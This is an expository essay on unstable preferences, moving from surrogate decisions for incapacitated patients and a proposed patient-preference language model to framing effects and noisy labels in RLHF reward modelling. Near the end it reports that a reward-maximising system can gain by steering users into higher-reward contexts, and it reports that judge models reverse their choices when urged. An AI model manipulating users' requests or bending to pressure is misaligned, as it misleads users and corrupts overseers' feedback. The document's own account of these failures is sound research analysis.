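Hospitals regularly treat patients who can't say what they want, and researchers have spent decades measuring how well other people decide for them. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped at home. Doctors revived her, but the lack of oxygen had severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, kept alive by artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

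The usual standard is substituted judgment, under which a surrogate, the person deciding on the patient's behalf, chooses what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question, what the patient would decide in her present circumstances if she could, and a moral claim that following that decision is right. When nobody can answer the factual question, surrogates generally turn to the patient's best interests, which *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes as whatever most promotes her overall well-being. The two standards can conflict. If a Jehovah's Witness would have refused a blood transfusion that could save his life, substituted judgment rules it out, but a surrogate thinking only of his health would allow it.

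People can spare their families this decision by stating in an advance directive which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. Most people never complete one, and existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises. Substituted judgment then assumes that the patient would have either accepted or refused the treatment. If S would have accepted a feeding tube when asked one way and refused it when asked another, her husband and her parents could both be right about what she would have chosen.

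### How often surrogates are right

Nobody can check a surrogate's decision against the wishes of an unconscious patient, so researchers study people who can still answer. In a typical scenario, the patient imagines that a stroke has left her in a coma and on a breathing machine, with little chance of waking. She says whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops, and her surrogate separately predicts her answer.

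*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, combined 16 studies of this kind, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's answer about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy. The evidence on discussion is mixed, though, as *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had talked with the patient were considerably more accurate.

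Earp and colleagues say that surrogates' accuracy seems to hover around chance. That sounds too harsh for 68%, since a coin toss would be right half the time, but a surrogate can do much better than a coin toss just by knowing what most people want. A study of 200 pairs, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked about treatments for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug and 97.5% of surrogates predicted that they would, so surrogates paired with strangers would have been right about 95% of the time. A statistic called kappa measures how much of the remaining room for improvement the surrogates used:

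kappa = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For a question about joining one kind of clinical trial, kappa was −0.02.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compared surrogates' predictions with those of a rule that used no information about the individual patient. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. Where a scenario gave no percentages, the researchers went by whether the prognosis sounded good or bad. The rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because the scenarios were easier than average.

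People who may have known the patient for decades predicted her answer no better than a rule that used no information about her. They may have misunderstood her, or she may not have had a fixed answer.

### Whether patients give the same answer later

Reviews seem to disagree about how long patients' answers last. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found that more than 70% of preferences stayed the same in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 newer studies covering 5,711 patients and found that in 10 of them, at least half the patients changed a goal or preference.

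Some of the difference probably comes from how researchers count. Murali and colleagues treated a patient as unstable if she changed her answer even once. The studies asked patents between two and seven times, and among the better studies, the share of unstable patients was about seven percentage points higher for each additional round of questions. Random error alone could produce such a rise. Suppose a patient firmly prefers comfort care but accidentally gives the wrong answer one time in ten. She will change her answer at least once 18% of the time if researchers ask her twice, and 52% of the time if they ask her seven times.

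However, noise doesn't explain every change in preference. Patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another study, those who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to switch to wanting aggressive treatment. A surrogate has good reason to follow a change made after a hospital stay, but a change made by a patient who misunderstands her prognosis may rest on that mistake. Following it raises the difficulties of deciding what she would want if she were better informed.

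According to *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, a handful of studies found that between 12% and 42% of older patients with several illnesses did not prefer any specific life-sustaining treatment or had not formed a preference, because nobody had explicitly discussed the alternatives with them.

Even an answer that never changes may depend on a question that never changes. To find out, researchers have to vary the question.

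### When the form decides

*Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial with real, legally valid directives. The researchers recruited 132 outpatients aged 50 or over with incurable diseases of the chest, such as lung cancer, and randomly gave each one of three forms. One form already had an X beside comfort care and refusing life-sustaining treatments, another had an X beside extending life and accepting those treatments, and the third had nothing marked. All three offered the same options, and patients could cross out any answer they didn't want.

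A larger trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), used the same three kinds of form with 515 seriously ill patients. In both trials, the form changed how many of the patients who returned it chose comfort care as their overall goal:

| Form | 2013 trial | 2020 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care already marked | 77% | 63.5% |
| Nothing marked | 61% | 49.5% |
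| Life extension already marked | 43% | 37.5% |

The form also affected decisions like the one S's family faces. In the 2013 trial, 54% of patients refused a feeding tube when refusal was already marked on the form, compared with 26% when acceptance was already marked.

The 2013 trial was small, and more than a quarter of its patients never returned a form. Counting them as not choosing comfort care narrows the gap from 77% versus 43% to 50% versus 31%. In the larger trial, the forms changed what patients wrote but not how long they stayed out of hospital, where they died or their quality of life.

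After patients in the 2013 study returned their forms, an investigator phoned them, explained the defaults, read their choices back and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only two of the 95 did. One sent in a new form that changed only who would make decisions for him, and the other never sent one. Halpern and colleagues conclude that many patients have no deep-seated preferences about end-of-life care.

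Patients might also have kept their answers to avoid trouble, since a directive needed the signatures of two witnesses or a notary. Or they might have taken the default as medical advice, although a nurse had told them beforehand that the forms were assigned at random.

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) largely ruled out these explanations by giving a hypothetical directive to university alumni and newspaper readers with an average age of about 50. Either before or after completing the form, everyone learned about the defaults and that other participants had the opposite one. They then filled in a second form with nothing marked, so keeping an old answer took about as much effort as changing it. Among people who learned about the defaults only after the first form, those who had started with comfort marked chose comfort for 47.3% of specific treatments on the second,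 while those who had started with life extension marked chose comfort for 36.3%. A warning before the first form reduced the gap on that form from 17 percentage points to 10.

However, the defaults did not affect these people's overall goals. In every group, more than 75% chose comfort. They apparently knew what they wanted care to achieve but not which treatments they would accept. Halpern's patients were less settled, since the form changed even their overall goals.

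Getting patients to think harder may not help. In a trial of hospital patients, *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* found that those encouraged to deliberate made much the same choices as those who had to answer intuitively. Their preferences may already have been settled, or both groups may have been responding to the same features of the question.

These findings imply a limit on how accurate even a perfect surrogate could be. Suppose nobody moves against the default, as in the pension example. Then, by the 2013 figures, 43% of patients would choose comfort on any form, 23% would not choose it on any form, and 34% would go along with whatever the form has marked. A surrogate who understood a patient completely, but didn't know which of the two marked forms she had, could predict the answers of the first two groups but could only guess for the third.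 If he guessed right half the time, he would predict the answers of 83% of all patients correctly, or 87% using the 2020 figures.

If he knew which form each patient had, he could be right every time. But for a third of the patients, he would be predicting the effect of an X that a researcher had printed on the form.

S never received a form. If her choice would have depended on which form she received, the question of what she would have chosen has no answer until someone specifies the form. Her surrogate can still honour any choice she would have made on every form. For the rest, he can use her broader goals or her best interests, but he can't claim that substituted judgment determined the treatment.

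### How much freedom patients give surrogates

Patients can make this easier by letting surrogates use their own judgment. In 1992 Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced dementia. They also asked how much leeway the patients would give others to override that answer if that was in the patients' best interests. About 39% would give none, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway. A surrogate with complete leeway can be faithful to the patient without matching any particular choice, while one with none has to follow the directive strictly, even if the form's default determined what it says.

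Patients who are willing to give leeway may still care at least as much about getting the treatment they would have chosen as about who decides. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues left open which matters more to patients. Later research found that patients strongly support using computer predictions of their preferences, which suggests that accuracy matters to them, but a patient can welcome a prediction and still want her husband to have the final say.

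Surrogates often want the final say too. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, a study of 26 experienced surrogates, found that 21 supported the idea of using a tool to predict a patient's preferences. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A major theme of the interviews was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Many families may therefore not be trying to choose as the patient would have, which is what substituted judgment requires.

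### A language model trained on one patient

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting an incapacitated patient's choices from a large survey linking people's treatment preferences to facts such as age and sex. Critics objected that even if the prediction were accurate, a patient's age is not her reason for refusing a feeding tube, and that respecting her would require using her own reasons and values.

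Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 by proposing the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. They would train a language model further on material by or about one person, such as emails, health records, answers to medical questionnaires, and choices between, for example, a longer life and a less painful one. Doctors and relatives could then use this "digital psychological twin" to predict which treatment the patient would want. The P4 would also predict how involved she would want her family to be, how certain she would be of her preferences, and how strong they were. It might predict that S would want feeding to continue even if most women like her would not.

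*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) replies to the published criticisms and says that the team hasn't yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype. The closest test is by a group that includes two of their critics, Starke and Jox. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to appear in health records, and a third added richer information about individual preferences. All three predicted participants' answers more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

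That result supports using predictors alongside families, but it doesn't test a P4, because none of the models was trained on a person's own writing. It also calls for the same caution as the surrogates' 68%, because if 65% of the participants had wanted resuscitation, a rule that always predicted "yes" would have been right 65% of the time.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that the P4 faces the dilemma in its title. If S had written to her sister that she never wanted to live on a feeding tube, her family could read the letter without a language model. If she left only shopping orders and holiday photos, it is hard to see what a model could learn from them about feeding tubes. The P4 would be most useful between these cases, where many small pieces of evidence point the same way but no relative could read them all. Whether such evidence predicts medical choices is still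 unknown.

Other critics point out that a language model's answers can change with the politeness or word choice of the question. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can test different prompts and reduce this sensitivity, and that people are sensitive to framing too. But if S would have answered differently on different forms, a P4 that always gave the same answer would be more consistent than she was, and her family could easily mistake that consistency for knowledge of what she wanted.

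Starke and Jox also think that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding the reasoning behind her preferences, and they doubt that a P4 could do this. Earp and colleagues answer that this depends on what "understand" means, and that people may not always reach their preferences by reasoning. The reply is fair, but it weakens one of the P4's main advantages over the survey-based predictor, because a model can't reflect a patient's own reasons for a preference if she had none.

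Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* suggests that people might see an accurate P4 as the ultimate form of substituted judgment, which would make it harder for relatives and doctors to consider the patient's best interests instead. If the patient never had a preference, those interests may be the right basis for the decision.

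### What could validate a prediction

Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can fully validate a prediction about an incapacitated patient. She can't confirm it while she is incapacitated, and she may die without recovering. Even if she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants. They propose comparing predictors with surrogates on hypothetical scenarios, as earlier researchers did. They also propose studying people shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, after they recover.

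These tests are reasonable for patients with settled preferences. For patients without them, the tests measure only how well a predictor matches answers to one version of the question. A P4 trained on forms with comfort care already marked could do very well on other such forms and badly on forms with life extension already marked, even though the patients were no different.

A better test would give people both kinds of form, months apart. The correct prediction would be the answer a person gave on both forms or, if the answers differed, that the person had no settled preference. The P4 is supposed to estimate how certain a patient is, so researchers could check whether its estimates were lower for people whose answers followed the form. The test would still miss some of these people, because Loewenstein and colleagues found that the default on the first form continued to affect answers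 on the second.

Developers would also have to keep the P4 from influencing the answers they use to test it. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style have suggested that a P4 could fill in a person's advance directive for her to approve or edit while she still can. This would let her correct its mistakes, but pre-filled answers changed patients' choices in Halpern's trial. If the P4 marked comfort care and she left it marked, her approval would look like evidence that it had predicted her preference, though she might equally have approved the opposite if the P4 had marked that instead.

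NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a different version now under development in Singapore, a "patient co-pilot" that does not treat preferences as fixed and learns what matters to a person by taking her through structured scenarios. The scenarios could help her form a view before she needs one. They might also shape her later answers and so make them match the P4's predictions, so a fair test would need a comparison group that had worked through different scenarios.

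Such a test cannot help S, who can no longer answer on any form. Her emails might show that she valued independence or feared pain, and her family should take that seriously. But if she never weighed those things against staying alive in her present condition, nothing she wrote could confirm a prediction that she would have refused the feeding tube.

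## What AI systems learn from feedback that depends on the question

A company that trains a chatbot on answers that depended on the question may repeat the effect in conversations with millions of users, whereas a surrogate who misreads a patient gets one person's treatment wrong. The company's annotators, unlike S, could answer a second question, but developers seldom ask one. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

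### One score from two frames

To learn scores from comparisons, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g = r(A) − r(B)

This is the logistic function of the gap g, written σ(g). People choose A half the time when the gap is 0, 88% of the time when it is +2, and 27% of the time when it is −1.

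Training starts from rough scores and adjusts them to reduce a penalty. Each comparison adds −log of the chance that the reward model gave to the response the person chose. If a share q of people chose A, the average penalty is

−q log σ(g) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(g))

The slope of this penalty is σ(g) − q, so training raises the gap when σ(g) is below q, lowers it when σ(g) is above q, and settles where the two are equal. For a single pair of responses, the fitted gap depends only on the share of people who chose A, whatever produced that share.

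Suppose a user asks how to cancel his late father's phone contract. Response A lists every step but is curt, while response B is kind but leaves out a step. One interface shows annotators the two responses side by side, so the missing step is easy to spot. Another shows them on successive screens, where the difference in tone stands out more. With invented figures for how often people choose A, the reward model ends up with these gaps:

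| Where the comparisons come from | People who choose A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| All side by side | 88% | +2.0 |
| All on successive screens | 27% | −1.0 |
| Half from each interface | 57% | +0.3 |
| 30% side by side, 70% successive | 45% | −0.2 |

The gap of +0.3 predicts that 57% of people will choose A, which isn't true on either interface. The ranking reverses in the last row, although no annotator has changed her mind and nobody has edited the responses. This happens when the share of side-by-side comparisons falls below about 38%, which could happen if a company let more annotators work on their phones.

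The last step of RLHF can magnify a small difference in scores. A system that always gives the higher-scoring response would send every such user the curt list if 40% of the comparisons were side by side, and the kind but incomplete reply if 35% were. The developers wouldn't notice this from the records, because they would also see 57% if 57% of annotators firmly preferred A and the rest firmly preferred B.

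What the system learns also depends on the other responses in the dataset. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that RLHF with many annotators amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how it does against all the others. The same applies to one annotator whose ranking depends on the frame. Suppose she ranks three responses A, B, C in 60% of frames and B, C, A in the other 40%. A beats each rival 60% of the time, while B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C. If every pair comes up equally often, B wins more often overall and gets the highest score, even though she would choose A over B in most frames.

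### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues used two public datasets to measure how often annotators' judgments shift. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings by 100 people of how harmful various prompts are. Both use scales that run to 100. The researchers used software to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called two ratings inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart.

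| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Median annotator's own rate | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (20%) | 56% | 24 points |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (36%) | 37% | 16 points |

These rates overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical responses. In most of the others, the annotator had scored two different replies to the same prompt, and one reply may have been better. The overall rate for PRISM is also unclear, because an appendix gives an inconsistency rate of 55% for 43,933 similar pairs at the same threshold.

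The PluriHarms figure covers seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the two prompts differ in ways that should affect the rating. For instance, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and the other asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. A careful annotator would rate the second as more harmful.

The other three pairs make the same request in different words, so they are a better test. About 71% of people's ratings for these pairs were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart:

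| Request | Average rating of each wording | Annotators more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Where senior bankers studied, and what | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |

One annotator rated the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues take large differences like this as a sign that people constructed their judgments from the wording. The averages support this for the reactor, where the second wording lowered ratings by 15 points, but not for the app. Many people rated the app's two wordings very differently, but about as much in one direction as in the other, which is what noise would produce.

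Even the reactor prompts may not be quite equivalent. One is about ignoring alarms, while the other is about maximising power output, which someone who knows little about reactors might take for a normal engineering goal. An annotator who made that mistake lacked information, and an explanation might have made her two ratings match.

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for people who had scored exactly the same reply from the same model more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores were at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by the likely cause:

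| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political opinion scored 63 and 85 |

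The table doesn't show that 57% of PRISM's scores are non-attitudes, because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistent scores and left out everyone who gave the same reply similar scores twice.

The classification also depends mainly on the content of the exchange. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a routine greeting, so they counted all 18 inconsistencies on such content as non-attitudes. That may be right, but the person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 might have been comparing it with whatever she had read just before. Repeating one question doesn't show whether she lacked a preference or was making such comparisons.

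### Why consistent annotators may look stricter

To find out which annotators were inconsistent, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variation in the ratings by the variation they would expect in a random set of that annotator's ratings. They counted a low ratio as consistent.

People in the more consistent half rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average rating was −0.65. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency, which would matter a great deal to a developer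 training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

However, the ratio compares ratings of different prompts, so it doesn't measure whether people would give the same prompt the same rating again. Someone who rates a mild question about privacy 20 and a plan to stalk a neighbour 95 counts as less consistent than someone who rates both 95.

The scale's upper limit could also produce the link with strictness. For example, two annotators might both rate five harmless prompts 0. The lenient one rates five prompts about violence 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The strict one would rate each of them 20 points higher, but the scale stops at 100, so she gives 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. The variance of the ratings for violence is 200 for the lenient annotator and 64 for the strict one. Dividing each variance by the variation in that annotator's random sets of five gives ratios of about 0.13 and 0.03. The lenient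 annotator therefore appears four times as inconsistent, even if both would give the same ratings again next week.

Ghafouri and colleagues report no check for this effect. They could test for it by limiting the analysis to prompts with average ratings near the middle of the scale, or by measuring inconsistency from repeated prompts. Until someone runs such a test, the correlation is weak evidence that people with unstable views are more permissive.

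The 18.6% figure also needs a comparison. According to an appendix, 17 verdicts changed when the panels included only the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 changed with only the less consistent half. Some of the changes therefore probably come from using a different pool of people, whoever is in it. A developer who kept only the consistent annotators would train a stricter model, whether or not those annotators held firmer views.

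Developers can't easily screen out unreliable people in advance, since demographics, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in how consistently people answered. But they can measure reliability cheaply by repeating some items. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would cost another $250. This would expose near-random answers, but to find answers that depend on the wording, developers would also need to ask the same question in different words.

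### Ratings against comparisons

PRISM and PluriHarms record ratings, but the Bradley-Terry formula takes comparisons. A developer can convert ratings into comparisons by counting the higher-rated response as the winner, but then a shift in how someone uses the scale can change the ranking. If the annotator always rated a rival response 70, the neutral answer about Kanye West would win on the day she gave it 87 and lose on the day she gave it 54.

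Asking her to compare the two replies directly avoids this problem, because she doesn't have to remember what she meant by 70. But the procedure still isn't neutral. In the experiments that Hsee and colleagues reviewed, features that were hard to judge alone counted for more when people saw two options together. If the same is true of chatbot replies, a missing step should count for more in comparisons and a pleasant tone for more in ratings, so the two methods would produce different chatbots.

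This is a prediction from research on job candidates and CD changers. To test it, researchers would have to give the same annotators the same replies in both formats, far enough apart that the annotators couldn't remember their earlier answers. There is some evidence that the interface matters even when annotators are only comparing replies. *Aligning to Illusions* cites 2025 work in which simple changes to the wording or display shifted annotators' preferences.

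### Swapped choices that people did not notice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu tested whether annotators would notice if someone replaced their choice. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some of the choices, workers saw one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked for a reason. Four times per worker, it was the response they had rejected.

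People failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps in which the reply they had chosen was replaced with the one they had rejected. One person had chosen a reply that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page showed her the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and she praised it for being specific and accurate. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

It is tempting to conclude that the original choices meant nothing, but the experiment doesn't show that. Wu's analysis of the written reasons suggests that many people retained something of their choice:

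| What the reason referred to | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The response the person had chosen | 34.5% |
| The response that replaced it | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either | 35.5% |
| The swap itself, which the person reported | 9.0% |

Someone can choose a reply for a good reason and fail to recognise it a moment later, just as a shopper can choose a sensible insurance policy and be unable to pick out its text the next day. The page didn't label the replies A or B or show them together, so annotators had to rely on memory. Some people probably noticed and said nothing, since nine described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards but hadn't objected to any of their four swaps.

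The experiment does show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence for the choice it explains. Annotators who are asked to justify their answers may make up reasons on the spot. To learn whether the choices were stable, Wu would have had to ask people to compare the same two responses again. The 91% is also not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because the swap came after the choice, when an ordinary RLHF project would already have recorded it correctly.

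AI judges may bring problems of their own. Wu tested fifteen language models, most of them now at least a generation old. When he calmly told the models that they had preferred the response they had rejected, nine almost always corrected him. But when he correctly stated a model's choice and urged it to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time.

### Wrong labels that accuracy does not reveal

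Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. He randomly reversed some of the labels in a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training comparisons and trained two reward models of different sizes on it. He then measured the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses in a separate set of comparisons. Reversing 16% of the labels halved this gap for the smaller model, and reversing 33% halved it for the larger one.

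Developers usually look at a different measure, pairwise accuracy, which is how often the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, 20% by 2.5 points and 30% by 4.5 points.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains much of this. Suppose 88% of people choose A, so the score gap is +2. If someone reverses 16% of the labels at random, the share for A becomes 0.88 × 0.84 + 0.12 × 0.16, or about 76%, and the fitted gap falls by nearly half, to about +1.1. A still has the higher score, and accuracy depends only on which score is higher. With enough data, random errors can't reverse the order of two responses unless they affect more than half of the labels.

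Frames can cause worse errors than this. In the phone contract example, every label correctly records what someone chose, yet changing the mix of interfaces reverses the ranking. Test accuracy again doesn't reveal the problem if the test comparisons come from the same interface as the training data. A reward model trained on side-by-side comparisons would match 88% of new side-by-side choices but only 27% of choices made on successive screens, and its developer would see only the first figure.

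Frames should also matter most when two responses are close. Wu reversed all the labels for the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, and this nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. A framing effect is unlikely to reverse every close pair, so the experiment shows where a reward model is vulnerable more than how much harm to expect.

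Wu also had a language model write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and let the damaged reward models pick the best. When half the training labels were reversed, the selected replies were no better than random ones, but the damaged reward model's own scores still rose as it had more replies to choose from. A developer watching those scores would think the chatbot was improving. Wu judged quality with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the test can't show whether those labels themselves depended on the question.

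### Moral choices repeated over two weeks

Old feedback can be a poor guide, either because it was noisy or because people have changed their minds. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as the years of life they would gain, their number of dependent children and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session had 60 questions, six of which came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the patients' positions on the screen so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

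The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answers to the repeated questions between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. Someone who answered by coin toss would depart from their most common answer about 34% of the time over six showings, so 20% is a lot. People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

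Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session to see whether people's underlying rules also changed. The models agreed somewhat less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was only −0.12. For the least stable participants, a model trained on one session usually predicted later answers less accurately as more questions went by.

Models trained on one person's choices also had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict an answer that the person wouldn't repeat.

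Participants who gave consistent answers to the repeated questions came to rely more on whichever feature they considered most important. They may have been working out what they believed, as Hoeffler and Ariely think shoppers do. If so, an AI system should follow their later answers. But they may also have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case their earlier answers deserve more weight. Keswani and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the choices which explanation is right, and suggest collecting people's reasons as well. That could help, but Wu's annotators readily gave reasons for choices they hadn't made.

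### Written instructions against past choices

An AI agent that acts for one person may never see a rating. It usually has her instructions and perhaps a record of her past choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared how well each predicts what people will choose next.

American adults chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. They then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agents' predictions. Real money depended on both the agents' choices and their own, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

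For each of the 267 people in the analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices from different kinds of information:

| What the AI agent received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Instructions the person wrote | 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

Past choices did better than written instructions, but only by three percentage points. Two well-selected past choices were enough to do as well as the instructions. Choices worked better for 46% of people, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two worked equally well for the rest.

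People were poor judges of which of the two agents would serve them better. When Ellis and Huang asked them to pick one, 56% of those for whom the choice mattered picked the more accurate agent, which isn't reliably better than guessing.

Ellis and Huang conclude that people have trouble putting their preferences into words. The success of the AI-written instructions shows that a description can convey almost as much as the choices. But the AI worked from those choices, and its descriptions were more than six times as long as the human ones. Their success doesn't establish that each person had a preference she could have described if she had been better at writing.

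The comparison also depends on Ellis and Huang's decision to treat a person's later choices as correct. They collected those choices in the same way as the earlier ones, so if choosing between lotteries makes people attend to the chance of winning, it will do so both times. This favours the agent that saw the earlier choices. An agent with the same information might do worse if it had to predict prices.

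Suppose a man writes, "I take too many long shots, so please don't take them for me," and then picks three long shots himself. By this measure, an agent that follows his instructions gets those three wrong. Ellis and Huang recognise that a person's true preferences may be unclear when his statements and choices conflict.

An agent that has both instructions and past choices must decide which to trust. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Two people who gave the same information to different companies' models could therefore get different decisions.

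### What the training should aim at

Developers could keep preferences as the target and build a better model of people's errors. In a common model, the chance of choosing an option depends on its value multiplied by a number β, which represents how reliably the person chooses. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they pick the better option more often. Developers can fit a different β for each annotator or each kind of question.

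This works for plain noise. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference for A. But a lower β only moves the predicted choices closer to 50%. It can't explain why people favour A on one screen and B on another, because multiplying the gap in value between A and B by a positive number never changes its sign.

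To fit such a reversal, the model needs a separate distortion for each frame. In the phone contract example, the true gap plus the distortion must equal +2 on one screen and −1 on the other. The true gap could be +2, with distortions of 0 on the first screen and −3 on the second, or it could be −1, with distortions of +3 and 0. The developer can't tell which is right by collecting more data from the same two interfaces and has to assume which interface is closer to neutral, as expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

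Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest treating many apparent errors as sensible ways of saving time and effort. A system would then give more weight to choices that people made after longer thought. This is reasonable for many mistakes, but in the kidney study, people who took longer were somewhat less consistent. They may have been slow because they found the choices hard, and extra thought doesn't guarantee a stable answer to a hard choice.

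Another approach is to give the reward model the frame each comparison came from, so that it can learn a separate score for each frame. It could then learn a gap of +2 for side-by-side comparisons and −1 for successive ones, instead of averaging the two. But the man cancelling his father's contract sees one reply in a chat window, which matches neither interface, so somebody still has to decide which score applies to him.

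Scores that depend on the frame can also reward a system for changing the frame. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show that a system which adds up its rewards across contexts gains by moving people into contexts with higher rewards, for example by persuading a user to ask for something easier. The Bradley-Terry formula makes this worse because it fixes only the gaps between scores within each frame. Adding 5 to every score in one frame leaves the predicted choices unchanged but could make that frame look far more rewarding than the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose systems that rank outcomes only within a given sequence of contexts, though they say it is unclear how to build these at scale.

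Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that annotators who judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless are mostly judging how well it meets a standard for a particular job, as a driving examiner judges a learner, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. On this view, RLHF uses people's preferences as evidence about the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should aim openly at such standards rather than at preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on them.

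The standard for a general-purpose assistant would be how a good assistant behaves. A good assistant doesn't claim to be certain about what a person values, admits when two options are hard to compare, helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best, and respects other people's interests. The woman's assistant can follow this standard even if she has no settled ranking of her two payments.

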